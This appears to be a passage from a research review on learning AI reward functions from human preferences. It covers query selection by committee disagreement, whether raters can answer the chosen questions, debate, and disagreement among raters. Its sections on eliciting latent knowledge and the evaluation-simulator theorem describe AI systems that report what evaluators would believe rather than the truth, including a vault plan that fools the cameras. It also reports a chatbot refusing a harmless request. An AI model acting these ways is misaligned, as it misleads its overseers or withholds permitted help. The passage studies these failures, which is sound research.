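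Another possibility is to use the model's own representation, so that hypotheses count as different if they rely on properties that the base model treats as different. Christian and colleagues' comparison of a small Llama model with a small Gemma model suggests what this would measure. For each possible answer, they took the two models' probabilities, p and q, and calculated

½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

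An answer scores about 0.48 in size if one model gives it a 50% probability and the other 10%, and close to zero if neither model would give it. When the models were asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, Llama's most distinctive answer was "Freedom", at 0.50. Gemma's was a pair of asterisks, the Markdown code for bold type, at 0.51, ahead of "Love" at 0.39. By this measure, the models differed at least as much over bold type as over freedom or love.

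Regret under the policy excludes differences that would not change what the policy does, and it would rightly prioritize the robot's reward for speed. But it can rank a fatal dose above a minor mistake only if someone specifies how serious each is, as the doctor did in the earlier example.

The most direct method is to ask a person which features are relevant. Tien and colleagues tested an ideal version of this, since they knew which inputs the true reward used. In the reaching task, deleting irrelevant inputs such as the joints' speed greatly improved the policy, and the more of them the researchers left in, the worse the policy did. In the feeding task, deleting irrelevant inputs did not help, because the network was misusing a relevant one. Nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face, so the network learned to reward moving the spoon further in that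 direction, even past the mouth and behind the head. Correctly listing "distance from spoon to mouth" as a relevant feature would not have prevented this.

Leaving a feature off the list can do more damage. When the reward network could not observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward also could not observe the food, yet it succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the missing information mattered for learning the reward but not for carrying out the task.

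In the scratching task, the network had all the measurements it needed but did not learn to detect a scratch from them. Performance improved greatly once the researchers added one input that recorded whether a scratch had happened. People may therefore need to name concepts as well as choose among existing measurements.

These results suggest using a person's list to order questions, and being more careful about using it to delete inputs. A mistake in the order delays a useful question, but deleting the wrong input prevents every hypothesis from using it.

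### Hypotheses stated in words

A list of features is easier to write if the hypotheses are readable. A neural reward model is a long list of weights, and a person who sees only two replies has to guess why the committee disagrees about them. Developers can instead state each hypothesis as a principle or a rubric, meaning a set of written criteria for scoring a reply, and have a language model apply it. The four hypotheses from the medical example might read:

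- A: prefer the reply whose medical claims are true.
- B: prefer the reply whose claims the reader will believe.
- W: prefer the kinder reply.
- L: prefer the longer reply.

For pair R, the developers could tell the rater that only the principle about length favours the second reply. The rater could then reject that principle, which would settle every similar pair. A rater can also distinguish A from B by saying that truth matters more than persuasiveness, without knowing the correct dose in pair S. The language model that applies the principle would then have to identify the correct dose.

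Researchers have started to extract such descriptions from existing reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) breaks a reward model's internal activity into many features and uses GPT-4o to describe each one from the texts that activate it. One feature was activated by structured calculation and programming, and another by ethical themes such as privacy and respect. If ensemble members disagreed over these two features, developers could use the descriptions to see quickly which disagreement was about values.

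However, a description based on examples may itself result from causal confusion. If all the texts that activate a feature are both ethical and formal, GPT-4o might name the wrong property. *RewardExplainer* (2026) guards against this by filtering its explanations with counterfactual tests, which check whether changing the described property changes the model's preference. It found six potential flaws from 50 pairs of replies scored by one reward model, including rewards for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Training on data built from these descriptions improved three reward models on two tests of bias while largely preserving their general ability.

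### Disagreement about written principles

Putting a hypothesis into words does not remove all ambiguity, because two readers can apply the same principle differently. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement among finished chatbots to find such cases in a model specification, the document in which a company sets out how its AI models should behave. The paper cites query by committee as a related idea, with the chatbots acting as the committee.

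1. They took a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs, such as "task adherence" and "business optimization".
2. Language models wrote requests that set the two values in each pair against each other, along with versions in which the user clearly leaned one way. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios.
3. Twelve chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request.
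4. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it), then placed the twelve replies on it.
5. The disagreement score was the standard deviation of the twelve placements, for whichever of the two values had the larger one.

A score of 1.5 or more counted as high. Six chatbots at 5 and six at 2 would just reach that threshold. One scenario is a request for a punchy paragraph telling a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

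The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three language models judged each reply, and a reply counted as flagged if at least two of them found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row of the table is based on 1,000 scenarios.

| Scenarios | At least one of the five replies flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
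| High disagreement among all twelve chatbots | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The middle column would rise even if the specification were perfect, because five very different replies are more likely to include a bad one. The last column is better evidence of a flaw in the specification, because varied replies should make it more likely that at least one complies. If all five fail, the specification may rule out every reasonable answer. In some of these cases, Zhang and colleagues found that the instruction to assume the user's best intentions directly conflicted with the restrictions on risky information.

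Disagreement also exposed gaps in the specification. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer alternatives and others offered nothing, yet the judges found every reply compliant. The specification was not detailed enough to distinguish a helpful refusal from an unhelpful one.

Pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of replies. One dispute concerned a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. One judge found no false statements in it, while another considered the omission a failure of accuracy. The results also depend heavily on the judging rule. Among the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five replies failed in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to fail a reply.

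This method largely avoids questions about formatting because it measures disagreement only on the two chosen values. A reply with bullet points and one without get the same placement if they favour a value equally. The list of values defines which differences matter, which a diversity objective does not do, but it also limits the search to conflicts between values on the list.

Some of the disagreement still had little to do with principles. Claude 4 Opus refused a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology that other models answered, and the researchers traced the refusal to a separate safety filter. The method can also miss conflicts when the models agree. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although Zhang and colleagues read the specification as requiring models to present any point of view on request.

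### Measuring the share of questions about values

For developers who use an ordinary ensemble, the most useful figure would be the share of flagged inputs that concern values. Zhang and colleagues built every scenario from a pair of values, so their results cannot provide this figure. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results cannot provide it either, because the study built its pairs around five features chosen in advance and measured conflict with people rather than disagreement within a committee.

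To study this share, researchers would start with ordinary prompts and replies not selected by topic. They would use several reward ensembles to rank the pairs by disagreement, then take the top 400 and another 400 at random. To find the cause of each disagreement, they could equalise one property at a time and recalculate the score. Equalising the length of the replies in R would lower its mutual information from 0.56 bits to 0.18, which would show that length is the main cause. S would stay at 0.36 bits because its replies already match in length and warmth.

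People who did not know which pairs the ensembles had flagged would then sort the remaining disagreements into values, facts and everything else. If 20% of the 400 flagged pairs concerned values, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. At that rate, developers would pay for five labels to get one answer about values. They could compare this with the random pairs to see whether selecting by disagreement had made those answers cheaper.

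## Whether people can answer the selected questions

A question about values still wastes a label if the rater can't answer it, meaning they can't judge it reliably with the time and information available. Selecting questions by disagreement tends to favour questions that raters can't answer.

The selected questions can be hard to answer partly because the hypotheses agree about easy cases. If one reply is more accurate, warmer and longer than another, A, W and L all rank it higher. They disagree only when the rater has to give up one property to get another. The questions also get harder as learning succeeds. In the high-low game, ten answers to a committee of two leave an interval that averages 0.6% of a page, or about three words if a page holds 500. The next question then depends on whether the rater's limit is 309 or 311 words, and nobody has a limit that exact. Searches that generate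 their own inputs may also produce some that a person can't make sense of.

| Difficulty | Example | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| The options look alike | A robot arm moving at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second | Selection near a boundary |
| The input makes no sense | An image halfway between a 5 and a 7 | Synthesised inputs |
| The comparison takes more effort than the rater has | Two long medical replies, one with a wrong dose | Hypotheses that differ over something slow to check |

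### A blur between a 5 and a 7

The best-known failure is the handwriting experiment with constructed images mentioned earlier. Baum and Lang had developed a way to build a neural network by asking questions. On simulated problems, ordinary training reached 97% accuracy in under a day for small networks, but for larger ones it was stuck at about 90% accuracy on the training data after 150 hours. Their method took one example from each side of a boundary and searched between them for where the answer changed.

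In an experiment reported in 1992, people answered the selected questions for a handwritten digit recognition task. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) write in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that a typical question showed a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people answered so inconsistently that the attempt failed.

A simple version of the search shows why this happens. It blends an image of a 5 with an image of a 7, pixel by pixel. If people call the half-and-half blend a 5, the next question uses a blend that is three-quarters 7, and so on. Ten questions locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the two images if every answer is right. But all ten images are blends, and the later ones are almost identical. If people guess, the search settles on an arbitrary point.

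Clearer images might not have helped much, since Angluin and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends. The same kind of search can work well when the answers come from experiments instead of people. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) describes a laboratory robot that designed and ran its own experiments on yeast, which either grows in a mixture or doesn't, however strange the mixture is. The robot spent a third as much on materials as a strategy of always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as running random experiments.

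Drawing questions from real inputs, the usual remedy, keeps out meaningless images. It does nothing about close calls or questions that take too long.

A digit classifier can also ignore its unanswerable questions. One standard that Angluin and colleagues use counts a learned rule as correct if it errs only on inputs where the person answered "I don't know". That makes sense for a blur, because it hardly matters what the classifier calls it, and for two nearly equal replies, where choosing the worse one does little harm. But a rater may also answer "I don't know" about two doses of a drug, where the wrong choice could be fatal.

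### Subtracting the person's own uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, given only that the ideal speed lies between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would split the possibilities in half if the person always answered correctly, but nobody can see the difference.

To fix this, they choose questions by information gain, the mutual information score described earlier. They interpret the uncertainty that this score subtracts as the person's own uncertainty about which option to pick, which is large when the options are nearly equal in value. Suppose a movement loses one point for each metre per second between its speed and the person's ideal, and all ideal speeds from 0 to 10 are equally likely. Someone who likes slow movements then picks 4.9 metres per second over 5.1 only 55% of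 the time. The table compares this question with a choice between 2 and 8 metres per second.

| | 4.9 or 5.1 | 2 or 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume removal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Person's expected uncertainty | 0.993 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Information gain | 0.007 bits | 0.76 bits |

Volume removal ranks the two questions equally, but information gain is about a hundred times higher for the question that a person can answer.

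Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "about equal". Their model has a threshold δ for the smallest difference a person notices. If the first option's reward exceeds the second's by d, then

P(first) = σ(d − δ)

P(second) = σ(−d − δ)

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(first) × P(second).

With δ = 1, the value in their simulations, a person who slightly prefers 4.9 to 5.1 picks 4.9 in 31% of cases, 5.1 in 23% and "about equal" in 46%. Without the "about equal" option, the same person would pick 5.1 in 45% of cases. An "about equal" answer can also be informative. For the choice between 2 and 8, it is about 80 times as likely from someone whose ideal speed is 5 as from someone whose ideal is 1.

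In simulations of four tasks, choosing questions by information gain led to faster reward learning than choosing them by volume removal, whether or not users could answer "about equal". Simulated users also made fewer mistakes on the information gain questions than on the volume removal questions, but only slightly fewer than on random questions. Adding the "about equal" option reduced mistakes further in every case.

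In the user study, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a task with a Fetch robot. For each task, each person answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen each question. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. Volume removal more often showed them two options they couldn't tell apart, and the difference was statistically significant in the two simulated tasks. In those two tasks, participants also compared the behaviour learned through each method and preferred the behaviour learned through information gain.

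The study required participants to pick one option every time, so it provides no evidence about how people use an "about equal" answer. It also didn't include random questions for comparison. Volume removal is a weak baseline because it gives its highest score to a question with two identical options.

The larger limitation is that the model treats a question as hard only if the options have similar rewards. In pair S, the choice between a right and a wrong dose, hypothesis A predicts that the rater will choose correctly 95% of the time. The score therefore counts S as easy for a rater who wants accuracy, although a rater who doesn't know the right dose can only guess. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the person.

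The penalty that developers can subtract from a question's score could also reflect the effort needed to answer it. One version that Bıyık and colleagues tested favours pairs that differ much more in one feature than in any other, because people may find them easier to interpret. For chatbots, the penalty could depend on how many factual claims a rater would have to check. But a fixed penalty lowers the ranking of the most demanding questions even when they are the most important.

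### Clips that look alike

Calculating information gain requires a probability model of the person's choices, but many systems that learn from video clips use a small ensemble instead. The ensemble's members can disagree about two clips of a simulated robot stumbling in slightly different ways, even if the clips look the same to a person.

*S-EPOA* (2024) first has the agent learn a range of behaviours, called skills, without any reward. It then uses the skills to select pairs of clips that a person can distinguish. In experiments, it learned more efficiently than existing methods and was more robust to imperfect answers. Removing parts of the system confirmed that the selection step helped.

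*CLARIFY* (2025) works with recorded behaviour. It builds a map of clips using contrastive learning, which trains a network to place some items close together and others far apart. Clips that people can clearly distinguish end up far apart, so the map helps to find clear questions. The paper compares its method with others, including one that selects the pairs of clips on which reward models disagree most.

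With a simulated teacher that skips unclear pairs, 47% to 76% of the questions *CLARIFY* selected were clearly distinguishable across four tasks, a higher share than for the other methods. *CLARIFY* also gave the best results on most of the robot-control tasks tested. Human labelers then provided 20 preferences per run, skipping any pair they found unclear. They could answer more of the questions selected by *CLARIFY* than of those selected by other methods, and they answered them more accurately.

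Unclear questions waste raters' effort even when a method is designed to avoid them. To give 20 answers, a rater has to look at about 26 pairs at the 76% rate and about 43 at the 47% rate.

A developer who filters questions for clarity should apply the filter only to pairs on which the hypotheses disagree, because a choice between a good reply and gibberish is clear but doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses. The filter will still remove some of these pairs when people find the relevant difference hard to see. For example, two clips of a robot may look identical if they differ only in how much strain its movements put on its joints, even though that difference matters.

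### Telling people what to look at

People sometimes don't attend to a difference they are able to see. This is likely when they demonstrate a task, because they have to control everything at once. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person guiding a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to think about it.

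Their method detects such features from how much they vary.

1. Measure each feature in every demonstration and calculate its variance.
2. Compare this with simulations in which the demonstrator either tried to control the feature or ignored it. The comparison is necessary because a normal amount of variation for one feature may be large for another.
3. Find the set of neglected features that best explains all the variances. A language model first removes features that people would probably consider irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple.
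4. Tell the person which features are uncertain, and ask for new demonstrations that take them into account.
5. Learn the reward from both sets, giving each demonstration weight mainly for the features the person was attending to at the time.

In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, this generally recovered the reward better than asking about randomly chosen features.

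Twelve people then guided a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations without any guidance, showed the movement it currently rated best before asking, or named the neglected feature. Everyone knew all four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid the laptop and people. The researchers measured the true reward of the movements that the learned reward ranked highest, as a share of the full range of true rewards.

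| Condition | Average change in reward after new demonstrations |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its current movement | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |

The gain is small, and it depends on how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues gave all features equal weight, naming the feature produced a change of −0.017, no better than the other conditions. When they applied the special weights to all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. However, the special weights are justified only if the robot has information about what the person was attending to, and it had that information only after naming a feature.

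The explanations changed people's behaviour. Participants who received them usually reported focusing on the feature the robot named, but became less consistent about the other features. Those who watched the robot's movement often misidentified the problem. The explanations didn't significantly reduce participants' workload. Five of the twelve preferred the explanations, five preferred to see the robot's movement, and two preferred no guidance.

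Choosing between two movements is physically easier than guiding a heavy arm, so in *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues used the same diagnosis to select comparisons. They tested it in two simulated scenes, carrying coffee past a laptop and a utensil past a stove. The standard method started from everything the demonstrations suggested, including misleading evidence about neglected features. Discarding that evidence produced a better reward than the standard method, by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene.

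Explanations had mixed effects in these simulations. With one neglected feature, they helped at first, but performance declined with further questions. The simulated person considered only the named feature, so the answers gave no information about how to balance it against the others. The robot kept increasing that feature's weight, and the other weights shrank because the total size of the weights was limited.

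The user study had 12 participants and varied whether the robot used the corrected starting beliefs and whether it named the neglected feature before asking. Participants answered ten questions about each of two tasks under each of the four combinations. Each change significantly improved the learned reward, and using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

Participants found questions easier when they came with explanations, understood their purpose better and reported a lower workload. But they did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they did not rank the conditions with explanations significantly higher overall. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features without guidance.

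Both studies tested explanations under favourable conditions, since the robot always named the right feature. The researchers also gave the participants their goals and scored the result against a reward function that they had written themselves. The experiments therefore show that explanations can help people convey an assigned goal, but not whether people would give more accurate answers about their own values.

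### Skips, repeated questions and explanations in practice

Angluin and colleagues provide a theoretical reason to let raters skip questions, since forcing a guess replaces a skipped answer with a possibly wrong one. They compare a person who sometimes answers "I don't know" with one who sometimes answers wrongly, each on a limited set of inputs. If a learner can efficiently learn a class of rules despite the wrong answers, it can also do so despite the omissions. For some classes, the number of questions needed with wrong answers exceeds any polynomial function of the number needed with omissions.

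Raters should have separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't tell". Suppose a rater doesn't know which dose in pair S is correct, and the only suitable button is "about equal". Hypothesis A predicts a clear preference, while W, L and B predict none, since the replies are equally warm, equally long and, to this rater, equally believable. Under the model above with δ = 1, the answer cuts the weight on A from 25% to 7%, so the system treats the rater's lack of knowledge as evidence that accuracy doesn't matter. When a rater chooses "I can't tell", the system should leave the weights unchanged and send the question to someone who can check the dose.

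Developers should also record which questions raters skip. If raters skip 60% of selected questions but only 10% of random ones, the selection rule favors questions that raters tend not to answer. The rule can correct for this by multiplying the information an answer would provide by the estimated chance of getting one. A 0.7-bit question that raters answer 30% of the time then scores 0.21 bits, less than the 0.36 bits for a 0.4-bit question that they answer 90% of the time. This correction is sensible when the options are unclear or nearly tied. If raters skip a question because checking it takes an hour, developers may do better to pay for the hour.

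Asking the same question twice, with the order of the options reversed, measures consistency. If a rater picks the better option 88% of the time and the answers are independent, the two answers will match 79% of the time. If the rater is nearly guessing, at 55%, the answers will match about 50% of the time. Fifty repeated questions are enough to tell these cases apart. They also show whether more repetition is worthwhile, because taking the majority of five answers raises accuracy from 88% to 99%, but only from 55% to 59%.

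Repeating a question removes only errors that vary from one answer to the next. Angluin and colleagues distinguish these from persistent errors, where the same question always gets the same wrong answer. A rater with a false belief about ibuprofen will make persistent errors. Some time should pass before a repeat, because a rater who remembers the earlier choice will look more consistent than they are.

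An explanation helps people notice what a question is about, but the learner has to account for its effect on their answers. Suppose the rater sees the ibuprofen pair with an instruction to focus on warmth, and picks the warm falsehood. If the learner treats this as an ordinary choice, the weight on A falls from 25% to 2.5%. If it assumes that the rater considered only warmth, A makes no prediction about the choice, and its weight falls only to 20%. The right weight may be somewhere in between, because people asked to focus on one thing don't ignore everything else.

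An explanation can also steer the answer by suggesting that the named feature should matter. Telling a rater that only the length principle favours the second reply, as the previous section proposed, comes close to telling them which reply to choose. It is safer to name the feature without saying which hypothesis favours which reply, and to let the rater answer that the feature doesn't matter.

Developers can measure how much explanations steer people's answers by showing the same questions with and without explanations to randomly chosen groups. With 200 answers in each group, a difference of more than about 10 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. The explanation could have changed people's choices either by helping them notice something or by telling them what to value. To find out which, developers could give a third group plenty of time but no explanation, and see which of the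 other two groups its answers resemble.

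## When a human answer does not settle the ambiguity

A rater's quick, confident answer to a selected question can still leave the developers worse off, because the rater may be wrong about the facts or another rater might have given the opposite answer.

Suppose earlier answers have ruled out W and L and left A and B equally likely. The rater then sees pair S, in which two equally kind and long replies give different doses, and picks the wrong dose without hesitation. A assigned that choice a probability of 5% and B assigned it 95%, so B now holds 95% of the weight. Another question of the same kind was expected to yield 0.71 bits before the mistake and 0.17 bits after it. After a second mistake, the expected yield falls to 0.01 bits, and the search moves on to other topics.

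Asking this rater more questions does not help, because A and B differ only where the rater is mistaken, and in those cases the rater's answers favour B. Accounting for the rater's false beliefs would avoid the wrong conclusion but leave A and B tied.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this problem with an AI system called SmartVault that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes a camera feed and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions with the best rating. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake would get an excellent rating, even though the predictor must somehow represent the swap to predict the video correctly.

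The natural remedy is to add a second head to the predictor, called the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Developers train it only on cases in which people are sure of the answer. Two different reporters fit these labels perfectly. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They correspond to A and B, and their answers differ only where a person would be fooled. If people got even one training label wrong, the human simulator fits the data better.

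The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for ways to train an honest reporter, and its *ELK prize results* describe 197 proposals. Some would train an ensemble of reporters, each on a random subset of the predictor's internal activations, in the hope that some subsets allow honest answers but not the simulation of a person. In ARC's counterexample, simulation needs far fewer activations than honest reporting does. Suppose an honest reporter needs 1,000 particular activations, a simulator needs 10 others, and each subset keeps any given activation with probability 99.9%. Then 37% of subsets can support an honest reporter, but 99% of those can also support a simulator. Giving the reporters different information therefore provides little assurance that any of them will be honest.

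### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues turned the problem into mathematics using causal influence diagrams, which show how facts, decisions and rewards affect one another. Their result depends on these definitions:

- A fact is latent for people who do not observe it directly. Here, the people are those asking the questions.
- An answer is truthful if it is correct.
- An answer is honest if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable. A football referee who trusts linesmen with 99% accuracy makes an honest but untrue call when they get one wrong.
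- An agent is robustly capable on a set of situations if it behaves optimally in all of them.
- An evaluation simulator gives whichever answer the evaluator would consider most probable.

The proof begins with two goals that require the same behaviour throughout training but conflict elsewhere. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly everywhere also behaves optimally for the right goal during training, so a method that accepts any optimal agent cannot rule it out. Friedl and colleagues apply this to one goal that rewards the true answer and another that rewards the evaluator's answer. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce an evaluation simulator, which pursues the second goal.

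They also prove a stronger result: if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. A rater who is always wrong about one drug makes learnable mistakes, but a rater who errs at random on one dose in ten does not, because the right dose is still the best guess about what the rater will say.

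Together, the two results imply that asking the wrong person can do harm. Before the search finds pair S, the training labels contain no mistakes about doses, and the trained system may or may not reproduce the mistakes the rater would make. Once the rater has labelled S and similar pairs wrongly, a system can score perfectly only by reproducing those mistakes.

The first theorem depends heavily on the assumption that training does not favour any agent over others that do equally well. Real training does favour some solutions, and nobody knows whether its simplicity bias would lead to honesty or simulation. The theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. It also does not rule out methods that examine the network's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest using to provide feedback.

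Some of the other assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice. They require the agent and the people to describe the world with the same variables, every question to refer clearly to one variable, and the evaluator to reason from a correct model of the world. The theorem about learnable mistakes also requires the reward to depend directly on the answer rather than on its effects, so it would not cover a reward based on what happened to a patient who followed the advice.

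### Better-informed raters

Even if the rater asks for correct doses, the developers need reliable labels to train a network that rewards correct doses. They could send pair S to a pharmacist, whose choice of the right dose shifts 95% of the weight to A. That choice is evidence against "what the first rater would believe" but not against "what a pharmacist would believe", which fits the pharmacist's answers as well as A does. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider a strong version of this remedy, in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. A reporter that reasons as well as possible from human knowledge could match all these labels and still fail to detect a trick based on physics that no human understands.

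One standard requires a method to work even in the worst case. Developers of a medical assistant can accept a lower standard as long as pharmacists know more about drugs than the assistant does, because few people could then exploit, or even produce, the errors that remain.

### Debate and AI assistance

When no expert is available, AI systems can help the rater. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the rater decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer.

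*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both on people judging claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people, using ten little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words.

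| Topic | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

An accuracy of 57.6% is still poor for a choice between two statements, but because it is above 50%, asking more people can help. If raters erred independently and each had the same chance of being right on every question, a majority of 101 raters would be right about 4% of the time at 41.3% accuracy, and 94% of the time at 57.6%. Real raters share misconceptions, so the gain would be smaller. Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related subtopic after the debate. Accuracy there rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that could easily be chance.

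The comparison with a single adviser needs care because Carro and colleagues assigned the adviser each of the two statements in separate runs, so it argued for the false one half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy look weaker than it is. The results are therefore better evidence about the danger of a persuasive but mistaken adviser than about ordinary AI assistance. That danger may grow with capability. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate.

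Replacing the human rater with a weaker AI model gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

Developers who use assisted raters should measure how often the assistance fails and in what ways. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying out the check. If those rates are at most 20% and 5%, a false claim survives one check at most 25% of the time and three independent checks at most 1.6%. A misconception that affects all three checks would remove most of the benefit of the extra checks.

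Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that debate and similar methods would fall short in the worst case even if they worked as intended. Finding a pattern through training may take much less compute than explaining it. A future model might predict how proteins fold, for example, while one that could also explain each fold would take far more compute to train. The raters would then understand less than the system they were judging, even if their assistants were honest.

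### Checking against what happened

Some questions have answers that developers can check without relying on anyone's judgment. Friedl and colleagues extend their football example by imagining that an infallible video review follows each match and the referee earns a reward for every correct call. His best strategy is then to report what he believes, even though he will sometimes be wrong. Real checks make mistakes, but if those are unpredictable, honesty may still be the best strategy. A check that errs predictably has the same fault as a mistaken rater.

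For pair S, the developers can consult a drug reference. For other facts, the evidence comes late or is ambiguous. A patient may recover despite a wrong dose, and waiting for the outcome would mean letting patients take it. Outcomes can also be faked, as in the example of the vault's camera, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu do not want safety to depend on adding more and more sensors. Checks are most useful for the few pairs on which A and B disagree.

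### Raters who disagree with one another

People who know all the relevant facts can still want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged each pair of replies. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting those where everyone's preference was slight or absent. In samples of the disputed pairs, the researchers identified ten sources of disagreement, several of which could apply to the same pair.

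| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model is capable of the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
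| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Length and format are among the most common sources of ambiguity, although developers often treat them as nuisance features. A feature can look unimportant on average because some people want more of it and others want less.

Errors are a separate class of disagreement, because a question of fact has a right answer. Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting among several human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% after a debate. Discussion was less reliable in panels of similar AI judges, where judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs. Diverse panels showed the reverse. Developers should therefore record each judge's answer before any discussion.

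A vote on how long a reply should be has no correct answer, but standard reward models treat it as if it had one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained some models on majority votes and others on every individual label. Both kinds predicted about as large a gap in reward between the two replies when people were divided as when they agreed. When the researchers used a small gap to identify divided pairs, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

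### What happens to a minority

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain what happens when a single reward function is fitted to such data. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, or even the day of the week.

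Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college applications and could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and annoys the other 80%, for a loss of one point each. Mentioning the grant gains 1.2 points per user on average. But users prefer the reply without it in 80% of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model scores the reply that mentions it 1.39 points lower.

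Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs, training ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. They also prove that, even with unlimited data, no method can always use anonymous comparisons to recover the ranking of replies by average benefit, because the comparisons record how many people prefer each reply but not how much it matters to them.

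Distributional preference learning gives each reply a range of scores instead of one. In the simpler version, a network predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each reply, and the probability that people prefer reply a to reply b is

Φ[ (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) ],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A divisive reply gets a large σ because it loses unusually often to poor replies and wins unusually often against good ones.

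The researchers tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, half of which ask which reply is more helpful and half which is less harmful. They hid from the model which question each rater had answered. The replies themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the mixture, so the method had detected that information was missing.

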